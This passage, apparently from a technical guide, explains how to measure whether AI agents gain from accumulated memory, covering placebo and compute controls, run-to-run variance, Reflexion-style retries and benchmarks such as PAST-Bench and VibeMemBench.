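Asawa and colleagues also split normalized gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Each domain has stretches of tasks with similar conditions, such as a run of poker hands against one type of opponent. On the first task of a new stretch, the agent can use only what it learned earlier, so the gain there counts toward stability. The gain on all other tasks counts toward plasticity, the ability to adapt to new information. The calculation weights each part by its share of the tasks and divides it by the same headroom, so the two add up to the normalized gain.

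The notepad agent on Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while plain context and Claude Code owed more of their gain to plasticity. ACE and plain context on GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, which the researchers attribute to the agents losing information when conditions changed. That explanation is tentative, because very few tasks count toward stability. In spectrum monitoring, even an agent that forgot nothing would get a small stability figure, because only three of the 90 scans count, one per stage, and the first of those comes before the agent has learned anything.

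The logs contain clearer examples. In sales prediction, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales for five years. When its score dropped slightly, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year, letting the latest feedback override what it already knew about long-run demand. In cohort studies, an agent had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies but dismissed 28 patient groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

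### Separating two stores

A gain doesn't show which part of the stored experience produced it. If an agent has both a memory store and a skill library, the tester needs four versions to separate them. Suppose they score as follows:

| Memory store | Skill library | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | 40% |
| Full | Empty | 50% |
| Empty | Full | 48% |
| Full | Full | 52% |

The measured gain from memory depends on whether the agent already has skills. Adding the memory store to an agent with neither memory nor skills raises its score by 10 points, a figure that helps in deciding what to build first. Removing the memory store from an agent with both lowers its score by only 4 points, from 52% to 48%. That is what the current agent would lose if its owner deleted the notes, so it helps in deciding whether to keep them.

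The skill library adds 8 points on its own and 2 when added to the other store. The separate gains of 10 and 8 sum to 18 points, but the two stores together add only 12, so they overlap by 6. This would happen if the shop's assistant had a note listing the steps of a release and a script that carried them out, since either could be enough to complete the task.

To get one figure for each store, the tester can average the gain from adding it over the two possible orders. This gives the memory store 7 points and the skill library 5, which add up to the full 12. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It's a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting either store.

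Overlap also occurs in real agents. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten combinations of agent framework and memory on ten models. Every version with memory scored higher than the same framework without it. But adding another memory system to a framework's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Eight of those involved Hermes, whose own notes and skills were already strong. A memory company that tested only against an agent with no memory would have reported a gain in all 11 cases.

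### Repeating the test and repeating the learning

Chance affects the comparison in two ways. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even with the same memory. It may also build a different memory if it repeats the same work, because one lucky early success or badly worded lesson can change what it saves later. The order of the tasks can matter too.

Testing one frozen store many times reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. To reduce the second, the tester has to repeat the whole accumulation run, starting from an empty store each time. Suppose scores vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) between tests of the same store, and the stores themselves vary by 4 points between accumulation runs. With 20 tests, the tester could divide the work in two ways:

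| Design | Typical error as an estimate for this store | Typical error as an estimate for agents of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One store, tested 20 times | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Five stores, each tested 4 times | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |

The company with the shop's assistant has one three-month history and wants to know whether those particular notes help, so it can repeat the test on its one memory store. A vendor that claims its agents improve with use needs the second design, because it has to show that the improvement recurs when new agents build new memory stores.

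The five runs in *Continual Learning Bench* are of the second kind, since each system builds up its experience from scratch in every run. But Asawa and colleagues ran the reset baseline only once for each system and domain. They reasoned, correctly, that task order can't affect an agent that forgets everything between tasks, but the agent's score can still vary by chance. In their results by domain, the margin of error on the gain is the same as the margin on the accumulated score, so it leaves out chance variation in the baseline.

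Luck could affect the reset score considerably. In poker, GPT-5.4's reset score ranged from 64.5 big blinds with Codex to 141.9 with ACE, over the same 120 hands. Some of the difference may come from the systems' different prompts and tools, but one run of each can't show how much. An unlucky baseline run would inflate all five of a system's gains.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five reset runs and uses the result as the baseline for every method that shares a model and a set of tasks. Averaging makes the baseline steadier, but the baseline runs have no memory system, so each method's gain also includes the effect of the memory system itself.

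### Measuring steps and tokens

Experience may make an agent faster without making it more successful. If the shop's assistant can always work out how to start the database, a note about it won't change the pass rate, but it will save several steps. A tester can measure the gain in steps, time, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Because lower is better for these measures, the tester subtracts the figure for the copy with accumulated memory from the figure for the fresh copy.

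Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, use success rate and token consumption as their two main measures. In one experiment, five agents started with empty memories, did the same easy task three times, and then did two similar tasks. All of them used Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which used GPT-5.5. These are the average token counts over the tasks:

| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | Change | Success rate |
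|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198,700 | 63,600 | −68% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252,000 | 99,700 | −60% | 91.7% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905,100 | 1,118,700 | −41% | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 355,900 | 226,700 | −36% | 65.0% |
| Codex | 128,700 | 115,300 | −10% | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw had almost the same success rate, but OpenClaw used nearly ten times as many tokens on the first attempt. Success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

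OpenClaw's average token use fell by 41%, but its median change was close to zero, from which Jiang and colleagues conclude that it hardly learns at all. Both figures can be true if a few tasks that had used very many tokens needed far fewer, while most tasks stayed the same. Token counts are often this uneven, so testers should report the median as well as the average.

*SEA-Eval* compares each agent with its own first attempt and does not run a fresh copy. This works reasonably well when the task is identical, but the result is harder to interpret when the task changes. GenericAgent's average rose to 139,800 tokens on the second of the similar tasks, and Hermes and Codex also used more tokens on that task than on the first. What the agents had learned may not have carried over well, or the second task may have taken more work. Running a fresh copy on that task would have distinguished between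 the two explanations.

Low token use can also be a sign of failure, because an agent that gives up early uses few tokens. For three of the five agents, Jiang and colleagues stopped any run that reached 15 minutes, which also limits how many tokens a failed run can use. One solution is to compare tokens only on tasks that both copies completed, and to report success separately. The codebase domain of *Continual Learning Bench* combines success and the number of steps in one score. A fix on the ninth of 40 steps scores 0.8, and a failed run scores zero however many steps it takes.

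The count should include the tokens the agent uses to write and organize its memory, which it often does after the task has ended. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides these tokens by the number of times the agent reuses the memory. If an agent uses 300,000 tokens to write its notes and they save 60,000 on each later task, it recovers those tokens after five tasks, provided the notes need no further upkeep.

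## Ruling out other causes of the gap

A positive gain shows that the copy with accumulated memory did better than the fresh one, but what it learned may not be the reason. It also has more text in its prompt, may do more work on each task, and may have seen the test questions before. To rule out one of these explanations, a tester adds another copy of the agent that has the suspected advantage but not the experience.

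### More text in the prompt

Extra text can change how a model behaves even if the text is irrelevant to the task. Testers can check for this with a placebo, replacing the agent's notes with irrelevant notes of the same length and format. If the agent scores as well with the placebo as with its own notes, the content of its notes did not cause the gain over the fresh agent.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used this control on agents whose software clears the context window partway through a long task, so they must continue from saved notes. At the first clearing, the researchers split each run into three copies. One kept its notes, another got blank files, and the third got notes of the same length from a different task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank files and by 11.5 with the wrong notes. Having some notes, whatever their content, therefore seems to add only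 2.6 points, although the wrong notes may also have misled the agent.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests notes on 111 coding tasks. Its researchers kept a task only if notes from earlier work on the same software helped a reference model solve it, then gave those notes to other models. Three of the models also did the tasks with a passage of everyday sentences in place of the notes:

| Model | Pass rate, no notes | Pass rate, useful notes | Pass rate, irrelevant passage | Steps, no notes | Steps, useful notes | Steps, irrelevant passage |
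|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 50.3 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 77.1 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 56.0 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

The irrelevant passage used as a placebo never raised the pass rate, so extra text probably doesn't explain the gains of GLM-5 and Kimi, though every difference in pass rate here is within the margin of error. The passage did reduce the number of steps. It saved GLM-5 7.8 steps, compared with 10.9 for the useful notes, and it saved DeepSeek slightly more steps than the useful notes did. Without the placebo, a tester would have attributed those savings to experience.

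Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores short lessons from past tasks, and found that the content of the lessons hardly mattered. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four groups of web tasks, but when they were replaced with meaningless symbols such as "%$#&", the score barely fell and sometimes rose. Someone who only compared the full store with an empty one would have found a gain and wrongly credited it to what the lessons said. But content did matter for other agents in the study, which used full records of past attempts. Replacing those with records of unrelated tasks sharply lowered most scores.

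A placebo memory can also have effects of its own. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a placebo memory about houseplants and measured which news outlets they cited. Overall, none of its five measures changed detectably. Two models, Opus and Fable, appeared to shift, but with that many comparisons, one or two such results are likely by chance.

More realistic placebos seem to be riskier. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's summary of its situation with invented facts in the same format. The agent then looked up more information in all 20 runs, and 18% more on average than an agent with no summary. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a study of models that combine several proposed solutions to a problem, used solutions to unrelated problems as its placebo. Of the 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer in the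 unrelated text. A tester who uses a placebo should therefore also keep the fresh copy, to see whether the placebo itself lowers the score.

In the full-history control, the tester gives the model its complete past transcripts instead of the notes, if they fit in the context window. This copy has all the experience but no memory system to select or condense it. If it does as well as the accumulated copy, the experience was useful but the memory system added nothing. *Continual Learning Bench* reports roughly this result for several systems.

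### A fixed source of knowledge

The shop assistant's note about starting the database may repeat a line in the company's setup guide. If so, a fresh copy that could search the guide might do just as well. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends testing this with static retrieval, in which a copy searches a fixed collection of documents. If that copy performs as well as the one with accumulated memory, the company could have had the same benefit on the first day by supplying the documents.

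The collection should date from before deployment, because later documents may contain things the agent worked out. Both copies also need the same limit on how much text they retrieve. In the framework's own test on questions about long conversations, raising that limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 3.8 points, with no change to the stored history.

### More inference

An agent with notes may do more computation on each task because it has to read the notes, decide whether they apply and perhaps check them. That extra computation can raise its score by itself. A matched-compute control gives the fresh copy as many tokens and steps as the accumulated copy used, so that it can, for instance, check its answer or try again. The fresh copy should not see the grader's verdict between attempts, because that feedback is itself experience.

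Setting the same inference limit for both copies is a weaker control, because one may stop long before reaching it. The tester needs to record how much inference each copy used. In *VibeMemBench*, GLM-5 read about a fifth fewer tokens with the useful notes than without them, so extra inference cannot explain its higher pass rate.

### Recall of answers

An agent may pass a test because it learned how to do the work or because it saved the answer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three levels of similarity between the tasks an agent has already done and the tasks in the test. For the shop's assistant, they might look like this:

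| Test task | Example | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | Repeat last week's release after undoing it | The agent can replay what it saved |
| A variant | Release a new version with different changes | The agent can adapt a saved method to similar work |
| A new task with shared structure | Set up releases for a warehouse program that needs the same order of steps | The agent can apply what it learned to different work |

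A gain on repeated tasks can still be valuable, because much real work is repetitive. But a vendor that says its agent becomes more capable needs evidence from variants of those tasks or from new ones. To get it, the tester removes test tasks the agent has already seen, along with near-copies, and searches the agent's memory store for answers to the rest. Under the framework, testers should also report how often experience made the agent do worse on a new task. The framework cites evidence that raw records of past attempts can have this effect where more general lessons do not.

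*VibeMemBench* kept each test task out of its own history and hid the correct solution from the model that wrote the notes, but it used that solution to choose which earlier tasks were relevant. A deployed agent doesn't have the correct solution, so its notes would probably be less well chosen.

### PAST-Bench

Xue and colleagues built several of these controls into *PAST-Bench*, which has 26 scenarios and 204 episodes. It pairs a run that has persistence on with one that has it off. Both start from a cleared context and differ only in access to stored material. Later prompts leave out the fact or rule the agent is supposed to remember.

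The scenarios cover four capabilities. Memory scenarios test whether the agent remembers a preference or rule, and procedural scenarios test whether it can repeat a technical workflow. Update scenarios test whether it uses a corrected fact instead of the old one. In information-gathering scenarios, the testers put a reference in the memory store beforehand and see whether the agent looks it up. A gain in these last scenarios shows that the agent can use its store, but not that it learned anything during deployment.

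Each scenario also includes control episodes, of four kinds:

- No-retention controls remove the earlier material, to see whether the agent can succeed without it.
- Distractor controls add irrelevant or superficially similar information.
- Stale controls expose the agent to outdated memories.
- Wrong-mechanism controls offer an incorrect skill or the wrong source of evidence.

Xue and colleagues accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these alternatives could explain. The distractors partly control for the effect of extra text. The comparison controls less well for inference, because the two runs have the same limits but may use different numbers of tokens. The episodes in each scenario also come in a fixed order, so the results do not show how much order matters.

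These are the gains for Hermes with each base model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Base model | Memory | Procedural | Information gathering | Update | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
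| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

All 28 gains by capability are positive, but they are much larger for memory and update (averaging 0.30 and 0.26) than for procedures and information gathering (0.10 and 0.08). So the evidence that Hermes remembers facts and corrections is stronger than the evidence that it gets better at technical work. Small differences between models may be due to chance. The caption describes these results as averages over three runs, but according to an appendix, among the Hermes configurations only those with MiniMax-M2.7 had three independent runs.

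With persistence off, all seven models did best at information gathering, where experience added little. Xue and colleagues also say that experience helps a model most where it already excels, but that is true only of the scores with persistence on, which include the gain from experience.

### Trace evidence

An agent can score higher with persistence on without using its store as the testers intended. Xue and colleagues therefore calculate a second measure, the mechanism-evidence score, from saved files and logs of the agent's actions. It checks whether the agent saved the right item, retrieved it and used it correctly. The score is the average of five parts, each from 0 to 1:

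- how accurately the agent saved what it needed
- how correct its answers were in episodes where it used the expected kind of retrieval, with zero for the others
- how well it replaced outdated information
- how well its performance held up on less similar tasks
- how little irrelevant material it saved

The researchers compared agent frameworks using this score, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the base model throughout:

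| Framework | Memory | Procedural | Information gathering | Update | Overall gain | Trace evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| nanobot | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gain, but Hermes improved on all four capabilities, while most of nanobot's gain came from update tasks. Nanobot's logs also showed no consistent pattern of saving something and later reading it. A tester therefore has more reason to credit stored experience for Hermes's gain than for nanobot's.

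The difference between 0.64 and 0.57 is modest, though, and comes without a margin of error. The measure also partly overlaps with success, because three of its five parts depend partly on correct answers or task scores. An agent may lose credit for storing a fact in a form the testers did not expect, even if it uses the fact well.

Xue and colleagues call the on/off comparison "a strong design control rather than a causal proof" and say the same caution applies to the traces. They suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting a particular saved item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which would give more direct evidence, as the placebo tests do.

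### Hermes+

The traces showed five faults in Hermes, and the researchers wrote a fix for each. The new agent, Hermes+, checks its memory before planning and marks which saved facts are current. It also ranks its saved skills, must read its memory before acting on anything that depends on the past, and overwrites corrected facts at the end of each session.

Over three runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the average gain rose from 0.13 ± 0.04 to 0.15 ± 0.06. This 0.02 increase is smaller than the variation between runs, so Xue and colleagues do not treat it as a stable overall gain. The gain on update tasks doubled from 0.12 to 0.24 but varied much more between runs. Hermes+ used about 2.5 times as many tokens per episode, so some of its improvement may come from extra inference. With other base models, the overall gain rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4, and fell slightly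 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

With persistence on, Hermes and Hermes+ both scored 0.66, so the larger gain for Hermes+ came from a lower score with persistence off. The effect is clearer when only one of the five fixes, the rule that the agent must read its memory before acting, is added to Hermes. The gain was then 0.17, but the score with persistence on fell to 0.55, so the score with persistence off must have been about 0.38, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Hermes. A change to the memory system can therefore increase the measured gain by making the agent worse when it has no experience to draw on.

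### What a gain of zero can mean

An agent may show zero gain because it stored nothing, even if its experience was useful. The tester can check this by opening its memory store. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, the coding agent did not create its built-in memory folder in any run.

Even if the store has useful notes, the agent may not have retrieved them. In one run from the same study, the agent made no memory calls. When the software put notes into the prompt automatically, the agent opened them within seconds and later searched for more. The notes were usable, but the agent had not looked for them on its own.

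The agent may also retrieve a note and ignore it. Logs show whether the note reached the prompt, but the tester has to change its content to find out whether it had any effect. Zhao and colleagues corrupted condensed lessons and found that, in most tests, the agents performed about as well as before. They suggest this is because many lessons are too vague, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved text, and a model's training is sometimes enough for the task.

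A useful lesson can also get lost in a long record. *VibeMemBench* examined 231 cases in which a memory system lowered a model's score. In 69% of them, the system found relevant history but left out the fix or buried it in a transcript. One such record was 334 lines long, while the benchmark's own note for the task was five. In 16% of cases the relevant history was never stored, in 13% the model read a suitable record and still did worse, and in 1% the system retrieved an unrelated record. Two AI judges that checked the labels often disagreed about whether a record was unrelated or just badly written, so the split between those two causes is uncertain.

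Finally, useful and harmful items in memory can cancel each other out. In procedural scenarios, Hermes with MiniMax-M2.7 gained between 0.11 and 0.14 in six of the eight scenarios but lost 0.12 and 0.23 in the other two, so its average gain was only 0.05. The tester can see this only in the results for each scenario.

The same note can help one model and harm another. *VibeMemBench* found 118 cases in which a note changed the scores of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. In 64 of them, one model's score rose and the other's fell, and the model that gained was almost always the one that had done worse without the note. The researchers conclude that a note's value depends on how much room the model has to improve.

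Chance could produce much of this pattern. Each model tried each task only four times, so it passed some tasks all four times by luck and would probably score lower on them in a second set of runs, even without notes. Tasks with no passes can only stay the same or improve. The gains and losses followed this pattern in all twenty combinations of model and condition, apparently including those with the irrelevant passage. To separate chance from real gains and losses that cancel out, a tester can run the fresh copy twice, using one set of scores to sort the tasks by difficulty and the other to calculate the gain.

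DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of exactly zero on the same benchmark is similarly uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.6 to +5.9 points, so the notes could have raised or lowered its score by several points without the test detecting the effect.

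## Reflexion-style agents: retrying a task with notes on past failures

A Reflexion agent has a very simple memory store. When it fails at a task, it writes a short note about what went wrong, then reads the note before trying the same task again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design, and researchers still compare newer memory systems with it. The effect of the notes is hard to measure because an agent that has notes has also had more than one attempt.

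### How the loop works

Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. **Attempt.** The agent works on the task until it finishes, fails or runs out of steps.
2. **Evaluation.** An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the correct answer, a rule of thumb, a set of software tests or another language model.
3. **Reflection.** If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and the verdict, and writes a note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
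4. **Storage.** The note goes into a memory that holds only the latest one to three notes, so that the prompt doesn't grow too long.
5. **New attempt.** The task starts again from the beginning, with the notes in the prompt.

In one example, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. On its first attempt, it takes the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then looks for a lamp elsewhere and fails. It writes a note that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. The note combines a general lesson with a fact about one room, and the fact alone would probably have been enough for the second attempt to succeed.

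### What the 2023 experiments found

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 134 text-based household tasks from ALFWorld, using ReAct, an agent design that alternates written reasoning with actions. The software ended a trial if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The Reflexion version then wrote a note on the failure and started again, while plain ReAct started again without one. Over 12 trials, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of plain ReAct, which stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. Both versions could retry, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference.

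The second experiment used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. To test reasoning separately from search, the researchers gave the agent the relevant passages. It still got 39% of the questions wrong, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. They also tested a version that saw its most recent attempt but wrote no reflection. Reflexion scored 8 points higher than that version, which suggests that the written reflection helped beyond showing the agent its last attempt.

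For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests and used them to judge its code. Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections in turn, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Writes and runs tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | no | no | 60% |
| Reflexion without tests | no | yes | 52% |
| Reflexion without reflections | yes | no | 60% |
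| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke some programs that already worked. Without reflections, it found errors but did no better than a single attempt. The results fit the claim that both tests and reflections are needed, but 8 points on this test is only four problems. Even if the only changes were four problems going from fail to pass, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight.

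Reflexion also failed to help in some settings. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. A weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of a set of Python problems with or without Reflexion. On another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, below GPT-4's 80%, partly because incorrect programs often passed the tests the agent had written.

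### Giving the fresh agent as many attempts

An agent with no memory also solves more tasks if it can keep trying. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it within six. A chart of tasks solved so far would rise steeply even though the agent had learned nothing. A fair comparison therefore gives the fresh agent as many independent attempts as the Reflexion agent, with the same stopping rule.

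*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repairing a program was not always better than writing new ones from scratch with the same number of samples. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reported that simple baselines, including plain retrying, matched the leading agent designs on the Python benchmark HumanEval. Reflexion cost over 50% more than one of those baselines.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, ran the control directly. Each task began with one shared attempt. If it failed, one copy of the agent continued with Reflexion and another without any memory, up to six attempts in total. They used WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks such as filling in forms. These are the shares of tasks solved within six attempts:

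| Test | Model | Retry without memory | Reflexion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | +6.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | +16.0 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | −4.0 |

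Reflexion did better than retrying without memory in four settings and worse in two. The largest gain, 16 points, has a 95% interval of 8 to 25, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the first row, the shared first attempt failed on 157 of 640 tasks. Reflexion later solved about 86 of them, but retrying without memory solved 76. A tester who compared only the first attempt with the last would have credited the notes with all 86.

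Bai and colleagues also repeated two of the 2023 experiments with GPT-4o-mini. The agent solved 76.1% of ALFWorld tasks with reflections and 74.6% without, and 49% of HotpotQA questions with reflections and 50% without. Retrying without reflections led to correct answers on 14 questions the agent had previously failed, whereas in the original study it never did. The 2023 results therefore do not hold for every model, though they could still be correct, since the models and prompts differ.

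Although the totals on ALFWorld were similar, the agent solved 15 tasks only with notes and 13 others only without them. Bai and colleagues suggest that a note based on a mistaken diagnosis can commit the agent to the wrong approach, while a fresh attempt may find a better one. When the software hid the notes on a random quarter of attempts, ALFWorld success rose to 81.3%. Bai and colleagues then built a system that divides the remaining attempts between following the notes and trying something else. It beat retrying in all six settings of the main test, though with GLM-4.7-FlashX the margin could be due to chance on both tests.

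Notes seem to help more when the feedback identifies the error. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that solve optimisation problems by a prescribed method. The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 cases. One retry with reflection solved 94 of these, compared with 67 for one independent retry. After ten attempts, the lead had shrunk from 27 cases to 7, so reflection mostly helped models succeed sooner. Reflection worked best when an AI judge had explained how the program broke the prescribed method, and the next attempt passed in 41 of 44 such cases. It worked less well when the feedback was only that the answer was not good enough.

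Both agents in this comparison had the same number of attempts, but the reflecting agent received its previous code as well as the written advice. To isolate the effect of the advice, a tester needs a third copy that sees the failed attempt and the feedback but gets no reflection, as in the 2023 HotpotQA experiment.

Agents given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of compute. Writing a reflection takes an extra call to the model, but correcting a program can take fewer tokens than starting again. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five attempts with error messages to five independent attempts at HumanEval, using four models. The attempts with error messages used fewer tokens with every model. They solved more problems with two models, tied with one, and solved fewer with the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. The independent attempts also used a higher temperature,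 which makes a model's output more varied, so the error messages may not account for the whole difference.

### When the feedback contains the answer

In the HotpotQA experiment, the evaluator compared each response with the correct answer, and the agent tried again only if it was wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objected that an agent outside a test is rarely told whether its answer is correct. The comparison also prevents retries from lowering the score, because an agent that stops as soon as it is right can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

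They tested self-correction with and without this signal on the same 100 questions that Shinn and colleagues used. With the signal, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. Without it, accuracy stayed at 49% after one round of self-correction and fell to 43% after two. A hundred questions is a small sample, but larger tests gave similar results. On 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the signal and fell to 38.1% after one round without it. On multiple-choice questions, though, the signal also rules out an option whenever an answer is wrong.

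These models are old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. But reflection can still depend on a correctness signal. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that earlier successes with reflection relied on one. In its tests without such a signal, reflection helped only when the agent used a tree search, which explores several branches of possible actions.

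The criticism applies less to the other 2023 experiments. The ALFWorld agent used a rule of thumb to detect failure, and the programming agent wrote its own tests. Many deployed agents also get some feedback on whether they succeeded. If the shop's assistant attempts a release and the website goes down, it can tell that it failed without an answer key. The test should therefore use feedback that the agent would receive in deployment.

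### Learning from a verdict or a correction

*Learning on the Job* compares two kinds of feedback that a business might already produce. Its three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They released their data and per-task results, so others can check their counts.

The agent handles 97 banking requests from a simulated customer. A task succeeds if the bank's database ends in the correct state. The agent does not know the bank's rules in advance and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. Each version of the agent attempts all 97 tasks once, then all of them again, for four trials in total:

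- The baseline searches the policy documents but remembers nothing between trials. This is the static-retrieval control from the previous section.
- The verdict version also learns, after each task, whether it succeeded. After a failure, it may save only a warning about what to avoid.
- The correction version gets the same verdict and, after each failure, the verified list of correct actions.

None of the versions stops after a success, so all have the same number of attempts. With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, they solved these numbers of tasks:

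| Version | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Verdict | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Correction | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 | 17.0% |

The table counts successes in each trial separately, so extra attempts alone would not make the numbers rise. The baseline stays flat, while both versions with memory improve. Corrections raised average success by 10.6 points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7), and verdicts raised it by 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the number of tasks solved from 26 on the first trial to 48 on the fourth, while the baseline stayed between 22 and 26. To save money, the researchers did not test the verdict version on Sonnet.

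The hold rate is the chance that an agent that solves a task in one trial solves it again in the next. On Mistral, it was 88% with verdicts and 65% with corrections. The baseline, which has no memory, still reached 61% because most of its successes were on a few easy tasks that it could solve repeatedly. The version with corrections solved many more tasks than the baseline, but was not clearly more likely to repeat its successes.

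The correction is very strong feedback. The agent has to copy the decisive actions word for word into a rule, and the software rejects any rule that leaves out an important value. When the same task comes back, the agent may only need to recognise the situation and carry out the stored solution. The researchers point out that the agent can't just replay a conversation, because the simulated customer talks differently each time. But the correct actions stay the same, so this is still a test on repeated tasks.

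The first-trial results also suggest that the agent mostly learned how to handle particular tasks. By the last tasks of that trial, its memory already held lessons from most of the others. Yet its first-trial score was close to the baseline's, so lessons from one task did little to help with others. The researchers make the same observation and suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule. A bank that sees the same problems repeatedly could still benefit a great deal.

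### Were the 22 tasks really out of reach?

The paper also reports that corrections "converted" 22 of the 84 tasks that the Mistral baseline never solved. Four failures are not enough to show that a task was impossible without memory. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each trial would fail four times in a row 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), and the researchers would then label the task as never solved. In four new trials, the same agent would have a 34% chance of solving it at least once without having learned anything.

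If all 84 tasks were like this, a second set of baseline trials would solve about 29 of them, but most must be harder, because otherwise the baseline would have solved far more than 13 of the 97 tasks. A better estimate comes from the published results, in which the baseline solved eight tasks exactly once in four trials. Each trial therefore solved, on average, two tasks that the other three missed, so four more trials should solve about eight of the 84 at most. This estimate is rough because it depends on only eight tasks, but it suggests that chance could account for a sizeable minority of the 22.

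Some of the conversions also look fragile in the individual results. Thirteen of the 22 tasks had only one success in four trials. The agent solved three of the 22 on its first trial, before receiving any correction for them. It failed the first trial and passed the next three on only four tasks, and this is the clearest pattern we would expect from a correction that worked.

A second set of baseline trials would show how many conversions to expect without memory, but the researchers ran each condition only once. Without that second set, it is fairer to compare successes on all 97 tasks than only on those the baseline failed. The baseline solved 13 tasks, and the correction version solved 32 at least once. It gained 22 tasks that the baseline hadn't solved and lost 3 that the baseline had. If corrections had made no difference, the gains and losses would have been about equal, so the benefit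 is almost certainly real. The verdict version gained only 5 tasks and lost 2, which could easily be chance. The evidence that verdicts help comes mainly from the rise across trials.

### Exchanging stores between models

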